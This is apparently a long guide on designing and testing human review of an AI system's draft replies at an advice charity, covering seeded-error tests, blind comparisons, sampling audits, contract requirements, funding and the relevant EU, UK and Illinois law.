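Planted errors that look artificial will give a misleading result. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, airport staff thought about a third of the fake images looked unrealistic. Before the test starts, an adviser who didn't write the errors should try to tell the planted drafts from ordinary ones. The charity should also plant some correct drafts to measure how often reviewers reject good work.

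The builder must then make sure that no planted draft reaches a service user. The safest way is to add a complete copy of an old case, rather than put an error into the reply to a live enquiry. The system marks the copy with a flag that reviewers can't see and blocks any outgoing message from it, whichever button they press. Once the reviewer has decided, the system shows that the case was a test and highlights the mistake. Test cases should not imitate someone in crisis, because a reviewer might keep a real person waiting while handling the test.

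Managers should tell reviewers in advance that the tests exist, roughly how often they appear and who will see the results, but not which cases are tests. Staff who discovered secret tests would have good reason to feel spied on. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate before testing began. That extra care may last if the tests continue. Airports use fake bombs partly to keep staff careful, because staff almost never see a real one.

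Suppose the invented charity's reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, a rate of 70% with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The charity knows that many errors get through, but it can't tell whether reviewers miss one in five or two in five. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%. If a second round of 50 gave 28 catches, the drop could easily be due to chance, while 25 or fewer would be a fairly strong sign that the catch rate had fallen. A catch counts only if the reviewer corrected the planted error or rejected the draft because of it, not if they only changed something else, such as the greeting.

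Three tests a day would add about nine minutes of daily reading, and the charity would reach 50 tests in just over three weeks. Spreading them over five kinds of error would leave only ten of each, and catching 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. It's better to concentrate the tests on the one or two kinds of error that would do the most harm.

The results are a poor way to rank individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 fakes per person before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than luck. They recommend at least 80% when a result affects someone's job, which by their formula would take about 170 fakes per person. At one fake a day, testing each supervisor would take about eight months. A small charity should instead use the test to judge its screen, training and workload.

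### Comparing drafts with answers written blind

Planted errors measure how reviewers handle mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To learn how often the system's drafts are wrong, the charity needs experts to answer real enquiries without seeing the drafts, and then needs to compare the two. Otherwise it has only figures like Caddy's 80% approval rate, which depend on the supervisors whose checking is in question.

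The UK's Department for Transport tested a tool that sorts the public's written answers to consultations. The tool first generates a list of themes, then, after staff have reviewed the list, identifies which themes appear in each answer. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a blind test, in which people analysed the answers without seeing the tool's work, and live pilots, in which staff saw its work and changed whatever they disagreed with.

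| | People could not see the tool's analysis | People could see and change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used | 11 | 32 for finding themes, 7 for matching |
| Share of the final themes that the tool had found | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy in matching themes to answers (F₁) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on matching, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The F₁ score combines the share of the tool's matches that people agreed with and the share of people's matches that the tool found. A score of 1 is perfect.

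A manager who saw only the right-hand column would think the tool was nearly faultless. Anchoring, which the Department for Transport acknowledges as a risk, probably explains part of the gap. But the gap doesn't measure anchoring alone, because the two tests also differed in other ways. They used different sets of questions, and some of the live pilots used a newer version of the tool. The reviewers in the live pilots also knew the policy area, while much of the blind test relied on paid online workers.

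One consultation, on transport strategy, appeared in both tests. The tool found between 64% and 82% of the themes on the consultation's three blind questions, and 84% across 19 questions when staff started from the tool's list. Reviewers who can see a tool's work don't always approve it. In the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), reviewers could change the matches made by Consult, a similar government AI tool, and the score was only 0.76.

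It also helps to know how often two people agree. On one question in the blind test, two of the Department's researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.77, and the tool agreed with a researcher at 0.60. On a question from a live pilot, two researchers agreed at 0.75, but the tool agreed at 0.92 with someone who had edited its work. Each comparison used only 50 answers. On the questions that online workers analysed, the tool agreed with people slightly more than people did with one another.

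This measure works only if people answer independently. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers that 125 people reviewed, and reports that the reviewers' matches agreed more closely with Consult's than with each other's. That could happen simply because everyone started from Consult's output. If two reviewers start with the same 100 yes-or-no labels from the tool and each changes a different ten, each agrees with the tool on 90 labels but with the other reviewer on only 80.

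A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, makes a different unequal comparison. It compares how often Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups (almost 83% of the time) with how often the groups agreed with each other (55%), which gave Consult two chances to match and each group only one.

For its own blind comparison, a charity could draw 100 past enquiries at random and give them to two experienced advisers. Each adviser works alone, using the messages and the guidance, and records only what the answer depends on, such as the deadline or whether the person qualifies. A third adviser settles any disagreements. The charity then compares these answers with the system's drafts and the replies that went out. At 10 minutes per answer, the first two advisers would need about 33 hours in total.

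This gives the charity an independent error rate for the drafts. But if 10 of the 100 are wrong, it has only ten real errors to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, so it still needs to plant some as well.

### The person, the system and the two together

A good catch rate doesn't prove that review makes answers more accurate, because reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. To find out, the charity has to compare the accuracy of a person working alone, the system alone and the two together.

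*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same experimental design, and AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks, with these results:

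| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Results were better when people created something, such as text, though not clearly better than those of the human or AI alone, whichever was stronger. A reviewer checking a deadline chooses between two fixed options, right or wrong, so the losses are the more relevant warning.

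Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI across 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average isn't enough to predict what will happen at one charity.

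Other recent experiments found that people struggled most when the AI was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgement did worse than unaided people when the AI was mistaken.

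The most relevant trial for advice work took place at Colorado's unemployment benefits agency. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, asked eight staff members to write follow-up questions on 200 past claims. The staff had an AI system's suggestions only in some weeks. Quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

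The reviewers had no significant preference for the AI-assisted questionnaires, and staff saved an average of only four seconds, which could have been chance. Yet all eight staff members said the tool was useful. Two who said it often helped them find new topics wrote better questions with it, so it may help some staff more than others.

The same reviewers tended to prefer the AI's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, although with only 90 comparisons this could also be chance. They also preferred the questions staff wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. Staff in the trial had no backlog and may have been more skilled than average. If Magesh and colleagues had compared AI-assisted work only with the agency's past work, they might have credited the AI with an improvement that came from better working conditions. The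 system was a small model that could run on the agency's secure computers, so a stronger one might have helped more.

A charity can avoid this mistake by comparing staff with and without the system over the same period. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests choosing at random who gets a tool first if it is introduced gradually. But a small charity will detect only large differences. To distinguish reliably between 85% and 90% accuracy, it would need nearly 700 separate cases in each group.

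The charity can also estimate when a reviewer lowers accuracy:

net wrong answers prevented = wrong drafts × catch rate − correct drafts × share spoiled

The share spoiled is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer turns into wrong answers. In the queue of 200, suppose she needlessly rejects 2% of the 168 correct drafts and half of the replacements are wrong. She spoils about 2 answers but corrects 22 (if all her corrections are right), so the check is worthwhile. If only 2 of the 200 drafts were wrong, she would correct 1.4 on average and spoil about 2. With a catch rate of 70%, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 1.4% of drafts are wrong. With a catch rate of 30%, the threshold is about 3.2%.

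Like the earlier calculations, this one counts every mistake equally, although preventing one lost home matters far more than introducing two wrong opening times.

### Trials of chatbots that advise people directly

When a chatbot answers service users without an adviser, its accuracy when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well they will do with it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenarios, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

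Some people left out important details, and some didn't follow a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But a charity still has to test a chatbot on messages that service users wrote themselves, because an adviser's summary already includes the facts a tenant might forget.

Following the advice doesn't necessarily help, either. In the British trial where 75% of people reported following GPT-4o's personal advice, they rated their well-being no higher two to three weeks later than people who had chatted with it about everyday subjects.

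A trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, had better results. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in those who used it than in those on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the bot with a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone was at risk or the bot gave unsuitable advice, so the trial supports using a chatbot with close monitoring but offers little evidence about one that a charity leaves to run alone.

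None of these trials measured whether someone kept a home or received a benefit, so the Centre for Homelessness Impact's trial should be more useful to housing charities.

### Moving a category from review to sampling

A charity should loosen the check one category of question at a time, such as which documents to bring to an appointment. Before looking at any results, it should define what counts as a serious error, such as an answer that could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline. Experienced advisers then mark 300 random, unedited drafts from that category. If they find no serious error, the charity can stop reviewing answers in that category before they are sent and check a sample afterwards instead.

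If 300 cases contain no serious errors, the charity can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this approximate limit. At a rate of 1%, a category with 200 cases a day would still average 2 serious errors daily.

| Random cases with no serious error | Highest likely rate of serious errors | What that rate would mean at 200 cases a day |
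|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 in a five-day week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a five-day week |

The advisers should work out each answer before reading the draft. If they only read drafts and miss 30% of the errors, finding no errors in 300 cases would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4%, not 1%. At 10 minutes per case, the audit takes 50 hours, and a charity will recover that time only in a category with plenty of enquiries.

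If the advisers find a serious error, the category stays under review while the builder looks for the cause. They shouldn't keep drawing cases until they get a clean run of 300. The rule is strict, because a category with one serious error in every 1,000 answers would fail about a quarter of the time. A bad category can also pass by luck. If a charity tested ten categories that each had a serious error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.

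This rule is suitable only where an error rate of up to 1% is tolerable. A charity shouldn't use it to stop reviewing eviction deadlines or benefit refusals, which the fixed rules always send to a person. Sampling would also fail the ICO's test for significant decisions. A charity can't replace the audit with the model's own confidence scores. The Department for Transport found that its model gave near-certain scores to every match it tested, including ones that reviewers thought were wrong.

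The Department chose sensibly where to loosen its checks. It kept a formal review of the list of themes, because the tool can't match an answer to a theme that isn't listed. It made the formal review of individual matches optional, since an occasional mismatch has little effect on a report about thousands of answers. A charity can't rely on averages like this, because each wrong answer from its tool goes to a particular person.

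After the change, reviewers might read 20 of the category's 200 replies each day. If the rate of serious errors rose to 5%, they would have a 95% chance of finding one within three days. At a rate of 1%, reaching the same chance would take about 15 days. In both cases, around 30 seriously wrong answers would have gone out by then. If the charity read half the replies, that number would fall to about 5. It could start by reading half and reduce the sample over several months.

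### When to bring back full review

A clean audit describes one version of the system, answering one mix of questions from one set of guidance. The charity should decide in advance which events will return a category to full review:

| Event | What to review again | When to loosen again |
|---|---|---|
| The builder changes the model or its instructions | Every loosened category | After a new audit of each |
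| The law, benefit rates or source documents change | Every category that uses them | After advisers update the sources and repeat the audit |
| A service user or adviser reports a serious error | That category, and others with the same likely cause | After the builder fixes the cause and the category passes a new audit |
| The catch rate on planted errors falls | Categories that the same reviewers audited | After other experts repeat the audit |

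Even a model upgrade can introduce new mistakes. When the Department for Transport changed models, its team had to rewrite the instructions and test the tool again. A builder who uses an outside company's model should find out when that company plans to replace it.

A falling catch rate casts doubt on the loosened categories, because the same reviewers may have missed errors in the audit. Giving tired reviewers more drafts could make the problem worse, so the charity should reduce their workload or bring in other staff at the same time. It needs some spare capacity for this, because waits rise steeply once the queue is nearly full.

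A lack of complaints is not a reason to leave the check loose. Some people give up instead of complaining, and others may fear the consequences of objecting, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out. Someone who depends on a charity for next week's food parcel may well decide not to criticise it.

### Keeping a person when the system is more accurate

The case for loosening the check is strongest when the system makes few mistakes and reviewers rarely catch them. People then wait for a check that prevents little harm, and some may get no answer at all. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that organisations should measure how often human review succeeds instead of assuming that it helps. It also cites research on how compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

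Accountability is a reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't always require someone to read every reply. A reviewer who had half a minute and no access to the case file can't explain a wrong answer, even if her name is on it. A manager who chose the sources, sees the audit results and can switch the system off may be better placed to take responsibility. But someone should work through the reasons for a benefit refusal before it goes out.

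A right to appeal also requires people to review cases, mostly after the first answer is given. In Colorado, people can appeal a benefits decision at a hearing before a judge, and quality teams audit a random set of decisions every quarter. A charity's appeal process could be simpler, as long as a different person looks at the case afresh. But an appeal can't help a tenant who believes the wrong deadline, so a person should still check that answer before the tenant sees it.

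Service users may also want a person involved for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Department for Transport's research found that the public were generally comfortable with AI analysing consultation answers, partly because people would still write the final response. In a national survey cited by the Department, only 30% said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. Neither result is about people seeking help with debt or housing, so a charity should ask its own service users. For low-risk questions, it could let them choose between an immediate automatic answer and one checked by a person, with an honest estimate of the wait.

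A charity that keeps a person alongside a more accurate system should give that person work the system can't do. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the comparison was exploratory and can't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In an eviction case, the adviser could phone the tenant to confirm when the notice arrived, and the software could then calculate the deadline from that date.

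## Writing the requirements into the agreement

If an agreement promises only that "a human will review outputs", neither side can test whether the promise has been kept. A supervisor who approved 400 drafts a day without reading them would arguably comply. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures don't show which outputs people read or how many mistakes they caught.

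A requirement is testable if two people looking at the same records would agree on whether the charity had met it. It needs a number and a way to measure it. One party should be responsible for it, because when two parties share a duty, each can wait for the other to act.

### Requirements for the advice charity

The hypothetical charity reviews the riskier half of its 400 daily drafts, including every draft its fixed rules send to a person. The figures in the table are starting points that the charity would adjust after a few weeks of measurement.

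| | Requirement | How to measure it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Every eviction deadline, benefit refusal and message suggesting suicide risk goes to a person, and so does every draft above the routing threshold | Before launch and after each change, the system routes all of 300 test messages correctly | Builder |
| Reviewer | Only someone qualified in the subject can approve a draft, and urgent cases need two such people | Each month, compare the names in the log with the list of qualified reviewers and find no mismatch | Advice manager |
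| Time | In opening hours, reviewers decide 95% of urgent cases within 20 minutes and 95% of the others within an hour | Time from the draft entering the queue to the decision, for reviewed cases only | Advice manager |
| Catch rate | Reviewers stop at least 70% of seeded errors in deadlines and refusals | Rounds of 50 tests; 29 catches or fewer leads to an investigation | Advice manager |
| Record | The log holds the messages, draft, sources, model version, risk score, reviewer, times, decision, reason and final reply | Each month, someone outside the team reconstructs 20 random cases from the log alone | Builder |

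The test messages should be in service users' own words, and the builder shouldn't see them beforehand.

The catch rate has a target of 70%, or 35 out of 50, but the investigation starts only at 29. If reviewers really do catch 70%, chance alone will put about 43% of rounds below 35. With the line at 29, such a team would face an investigation in about one round in 20. A team whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would face one nine times in ten. (Comparing two rounds with each other takes a bigger drop, because chance affects both.)

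The manager should report the time and the catch rate together, since a team can easily meet the first by skimming.

### What each side provides

The builder supplies the review screen, the routing, a log that the nonprofit can search and export, a switch that stops automatic replies, and a tool for planting test cases that can never reach a service user. The nonprofit writes the fixed rules and keeps the guidance documents current. It trains the reviewers, pays for their hours and gives them written authority to reject a draft.

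The catch rate depends on both the builder and the charity, so the agreement should set out how to find the cause of a low rate. The charity can give the same reviewers new tests with twice as much time. If they do much better, the workload is the problem, and the charity has to add reviewer hours or send fewer cases to review. If they don't, an experienced adviser can check whether the screen showed the facts a reviewer needed in the cases they missed. The builder pays to fix the screen if it didn't, and the charity pays for training if it did.

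The builder can guarantee that the review screen, log and test tool work, but it can't reasonably guarantee what share of errors reviewers will catch, because that depends on the nonprofit's staff. The nonprofit can hold back part of the fee until its reviewers have tried these tools on realistic cases. If an in-house team builds the system, dividing responsibility this way still helps, as long as the person who changes the model isn't the only one who approves the change.

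### When no reviewer is on duty

The agreement should state that the system never sends a draft awaiting review just because time has passed. To test this, the charity can log out all its reviewers one evening and submit ten test messages that need human review. None of the drafts should go out, and each sender should immediately get an acknowledgement with the time someone will read the message and a list of other services open now. If no suitable crisis service is open at that hour, the charity should either have someone on call or close the chat overnight.

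Staff are also sometimes ill or on leave during opening hours. The agreement can set out which work to postpone when this happens. Staff first postpone sampling replies already sent, which can wait a day, and then routine reviews, with a message telling people about the delay. They always review cases under the fixed rules.

### Who may change the system, and who may stop it

A duty supervisor can move the routing threshold within limits the advice manager has set, and only the manager can change those limits. Changing the fixed rules also requires the director's approval. The builder proposes changes to the model, its instructions or its sources, but can't release them until the manager has seen the test results and agreed in writing. The log's version number shows whether anyone broke this rule. NEDA and the company running Tessa disagreed about whether their contract covered the change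 that let the bot generate text, so the agreement should name that kind of change.

*Where Should International NGOs Start Their Generative AI Journey?* (Haikin, 2026) puts the update cycle of the main AI models at three to six months, or two to four versions a year. Retesting each version with a new 50-hour audit would take 100 to 200 hours a year for every category that the charity had moved to sampling. The charity may prefer to skip some versions, so the agreement should require the builder to give notice of a model change and keep the old model running for as long as the model's supplier allows.

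Any supervisor should be able to stop automatic replies without asking permission, and the charity can run a quarterly drill to check that supervisors can do this within five minutes. After a harmful answer, the builder preserves the logs and searches them for other people who received the same mistake, and the charity contacts those people. The advice manager decides when to restart automatic replies.

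The agreement also needs its own definition of an incident. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A tenant's missed deadline probably wouldn't always count. The charity could define an incident as any wrong answer that caused someone to lose a home or a payment or put them in danger, or that would have done so if nobody had noticed it.

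### When the builder leaves

A builder may close, lose interest or raise its prices, so the nonprofit should own the fixed rules, instructions, approved answers, test cases and logs, and be able to export them in a format another builder can use. It should also hold the account with the model's supplier in its own name.

Fine argues in *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* that nonprofits can now build and customise more of their essential technology themselves. Her example is a charity founder with no coding experience who used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to add a map to her website. Years earlier she had paid a developer $7,000 for the site. The example is weak evidence that staff could safely maintain a review queue, where a fault could send a tenant the wrong deadline rather than just embarrass the charity. Still, it suggests that a nonprofit with its own records has more options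 than it used to.

Even with a good export, the charity may be without a working system for a while. At 10 minutes per reply, four supervisors working five-hour shifts could then answer only 120 of the day's 400 enquiries by hand. A notice period of several months would give the charity time to find a replacement, and a list of which enquiries to answer first would help if the builder failed without notice.

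### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, notes that the original 2021 proposal contained less detail on these duties.

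A nonprofit can't assume that the builder of its AI system is the provider. Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, an organisation can also be a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A charity that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand may therefore be both provider and deployer, whatever the contract calls the builder.

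The Act's high-risk duties apply to few advice services. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, but only when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses them. It also includes systems that prioritise emergency calls. A chatbot that explains housing rights is probably not on the list, though it must make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. A nonprofit outside the EU can fall under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output.

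These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Most nonprofit software would be stand-alone. The amendment also softened a duty on all deployers, including those with low-risk systems. They must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough. The duty also covers other people who operate the system on the deployer's behalf, which would include volunteers.

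### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to decisions of this kind.

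An organisation that produces a score for someone else to use can still be subject to the rule. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. The same could apply to a charity that scores families' need and sends the scores to a council, even if a council officer makes the final decision.

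In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Organisations may now make most such decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, which a charity assessing disability benefits would almost certainly hold.

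Whether the UK rules apply depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The reviewer has to assess each decision before it takes effect. The ICO expects her to have the authority to change it, to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and to take the relevant facts into account. The organisation should keep a record of her role. The worked requirements would supply most of the evidence, but a log of clicks can't prove that she considered the facts, and her written reason is better evidence of that.

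The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that if nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision, the organisation must explain it to the person affected, let her respond to it and contest it, and have a human review it if she asks. The organisation normally has a month to act on her request. That is too slow for a tenant with a 14-day deadline, so the charity's agreement should require the human review within one working day.

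The hardest case for an advice charity to classify is a chatbot telling someone she doesn't qualify for a benefit. The charity could argue that this isn't a significant decision, because it isn't refusing the benefit and she can still apply. It could also argue the opposite, because the ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached by analysis that may influence actions or engage someone's rights, and lists effects on a person's finances among the signs of a significant one. The invented charity doesn't have to settle the question because its fixed rules already send every such answer to a qualified person.

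LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology body and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that wider data protection law can require human review even when these rules don't apply. The ICO's guidance is still a draft, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) says the statutory code that will follow it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

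### AI in therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals can use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for support such as keeping notes. They can't let it make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

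For therapy, then, neither escalation nor reviewing a sample of the chatbot's replies afterwards is enough. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. But it defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, so a nonprofit whose chatbot coaches distressed people would need legal advice on whether it is exempt.

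The table shows how these laws apply to four kinds of nonprofit system. It is a rough guide, because small details of how a service works can change the answer.

| System | AI Act's high-risk duties | GDPR or UK rules on automated decisions | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that explains housing rights | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Tool that decides who gets housing support on a council's behalf | Yes, in the EU | Yes, unless a person is meaningfully involved | No |
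| Tool that shares out a charity's own hardship fund | Probably not | Yes, if the effect on applicants is significant and no person is meaningfully involved | No |
| Chatbot that treats eating disorders | Possibly, if it is a medical device or reads emotions from voice or face | Usually not, unless it decides who gets treatment | Yes, for people in Illinois |

### Whether oversight duties shift the blame

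Some legal scholars think that requiring human oversight can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because that person takes the blame for the system's failures, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In 2022 Ben Green, who also ran one of the experiments on predicting defendants' behaviour, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He wants organisations to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

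The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer. If a reviewer gets half a minute per draft and no case file, regulators would have evidence that the deployer had broken Article 26. But that doesn't stop a manager from disciplining the volunteer whose name is in the log. Most advice chatbots also fall outside Article 26.

The agreement can deal with part of the problem by ruling out disciplinary action over a missed error when the charity hadn't provided the hours, training or information it promised. Running the seeded-error test before launch also meets part of what Green asks for.

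### Paying for the reviewers

A funder can pay once to build a system, but reviewing its drafts is a yearly cost. The budget below assumes 250 working days a year and staff time at £25 an hour, including employer's costs. It uses the earlier timings, with 3.8 minutes to review and correct each draft.

| Work | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and correcting 200 drafts a day | 3,170 | £79,250 |
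| Second reader for 28 urgent cases a day, and extra questions on 40 refusals and deadlines | 460 | £11,500 |
| Three seeded errors a day, and a sample of 20 automatic replies | 290 | £7,250 |
| Spare time for rushes and breaks | 1,080 | £27,000 |
| Practice without the system | 200 | £5,000 |
| Two 50-hour audits after model changes | 100 | £2,500 |
| Total | 5,300 | £132,500 |

The first three rows come to 3,920 hours. Three supervisors working five hours a day provide only 3,750, so the charity needs a fourth, who also provides the spare time. The total is about £1.33 per enquiry. If a £60,000 grant had paid for the software, three years of checking would cost more than six times the grant. Some of the money may already be in the budget as supervisors' salaries, in which case the charity would lose the work those supervisors stop doing rather than spend that money again.

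Few funders pay for any of this. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, cited by eJewishPhilanthropy, only 11% of American foundations gave any support, financial or otherwise, for putting AI to use. Fewer than one in five nonprofit leaders said a funder had raised the subject. In another survey, by Fast Forward, 84% of nonprofits already using AI said more funding was what they needed most to continue. These figures don't separate building AI systems from reviewing their output, so they don't show how many funders would pay a supervisor.

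Grants also tend to fix each budget line for a year, but PollyLabs told one funder that it couldn't say whether a system would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Reviewers' hours are much easier to predict, so a nonprofit could ask for a fixed line for reviewers and a flexible one for software. Unrestricted funding, which the One8 Foundation in Boston gives its grantees, would cover both. But one donor described in the same article backs AI projects that aim to add no ongoing operating costs, and a system that needs reviewers can meet that aim only if it saves at least as much elsewhere as the reviewers cost.

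If the money for reviewers runs out, the charity should reduce what the system is allowed to answer. The agreement could require the director to confirm each year that the reviewers' hours are funded. If they aren't, it could let the builder switch off the categories of questions that depend on review.

### Which sector guidance can be tested

Haikin found that few international aid organisations had turned their AI principles into clear operational policies. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guidance comes closer than most statements of principle, and much of it can go directly into the charity's requirements. The Academy tells organisations to decide before launch where a person must review outputs, and the charity can use the 300 test messages to check that this review happens. The Academy also asks organisations to match reviewers to decisions by knowledge and authority. The charity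 can use the log to confirm that a reviewer was on the qualified list, and seeded errors to test whether the people on that list are qualified in practice.

The guide's advice to document every override is testable but incomplete, because a log of overrides leaves out the drafts that reviewers approved, including the wrong ones. The charity should record approvals in the same detail. The guide also recommends making overrides easy. A charity can test this by timing how long reviewers take to reject a draft and to approve one, and by checking that both count as finished work.

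Training staff to question outputs is harder to verify. Attendance records would show only that staff took the course. If they caught a larger share of errors afterwards without rejecting more correct outputs, that would be some evidence that the training helped. The same guide suggests giving affected people a way to challenge decisions. To test this, someone can pose as a service user, ask to speak to a person and time the wait.

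The Humanitarian Leadership Academy wants a named human accountable for every decision that AI informs, and anyone can check whether a person has been named. The charity should name the advice manager, who controls the hours and can stop the system. Naming the reviewer would put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she would take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

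Some of the guide's other advice can't serve as a requirement as written. No one can test whether a reviewer trusted her instinct about a finding that looked "suspiciously neat". One question on the guide's checklist is who trained the model and on what data. A nonprofit should ask the builder this before signing, because a reviewer can't investigate it for each draft. Another question is whether an output reflects local context, including what might be missing, and a busy reviewer can tick yes without looking. A testable version for the advice charity would require her to write down the fact the answer depends on, such as the date the notice arrived, so that someone else could check it against the tenant's messages.
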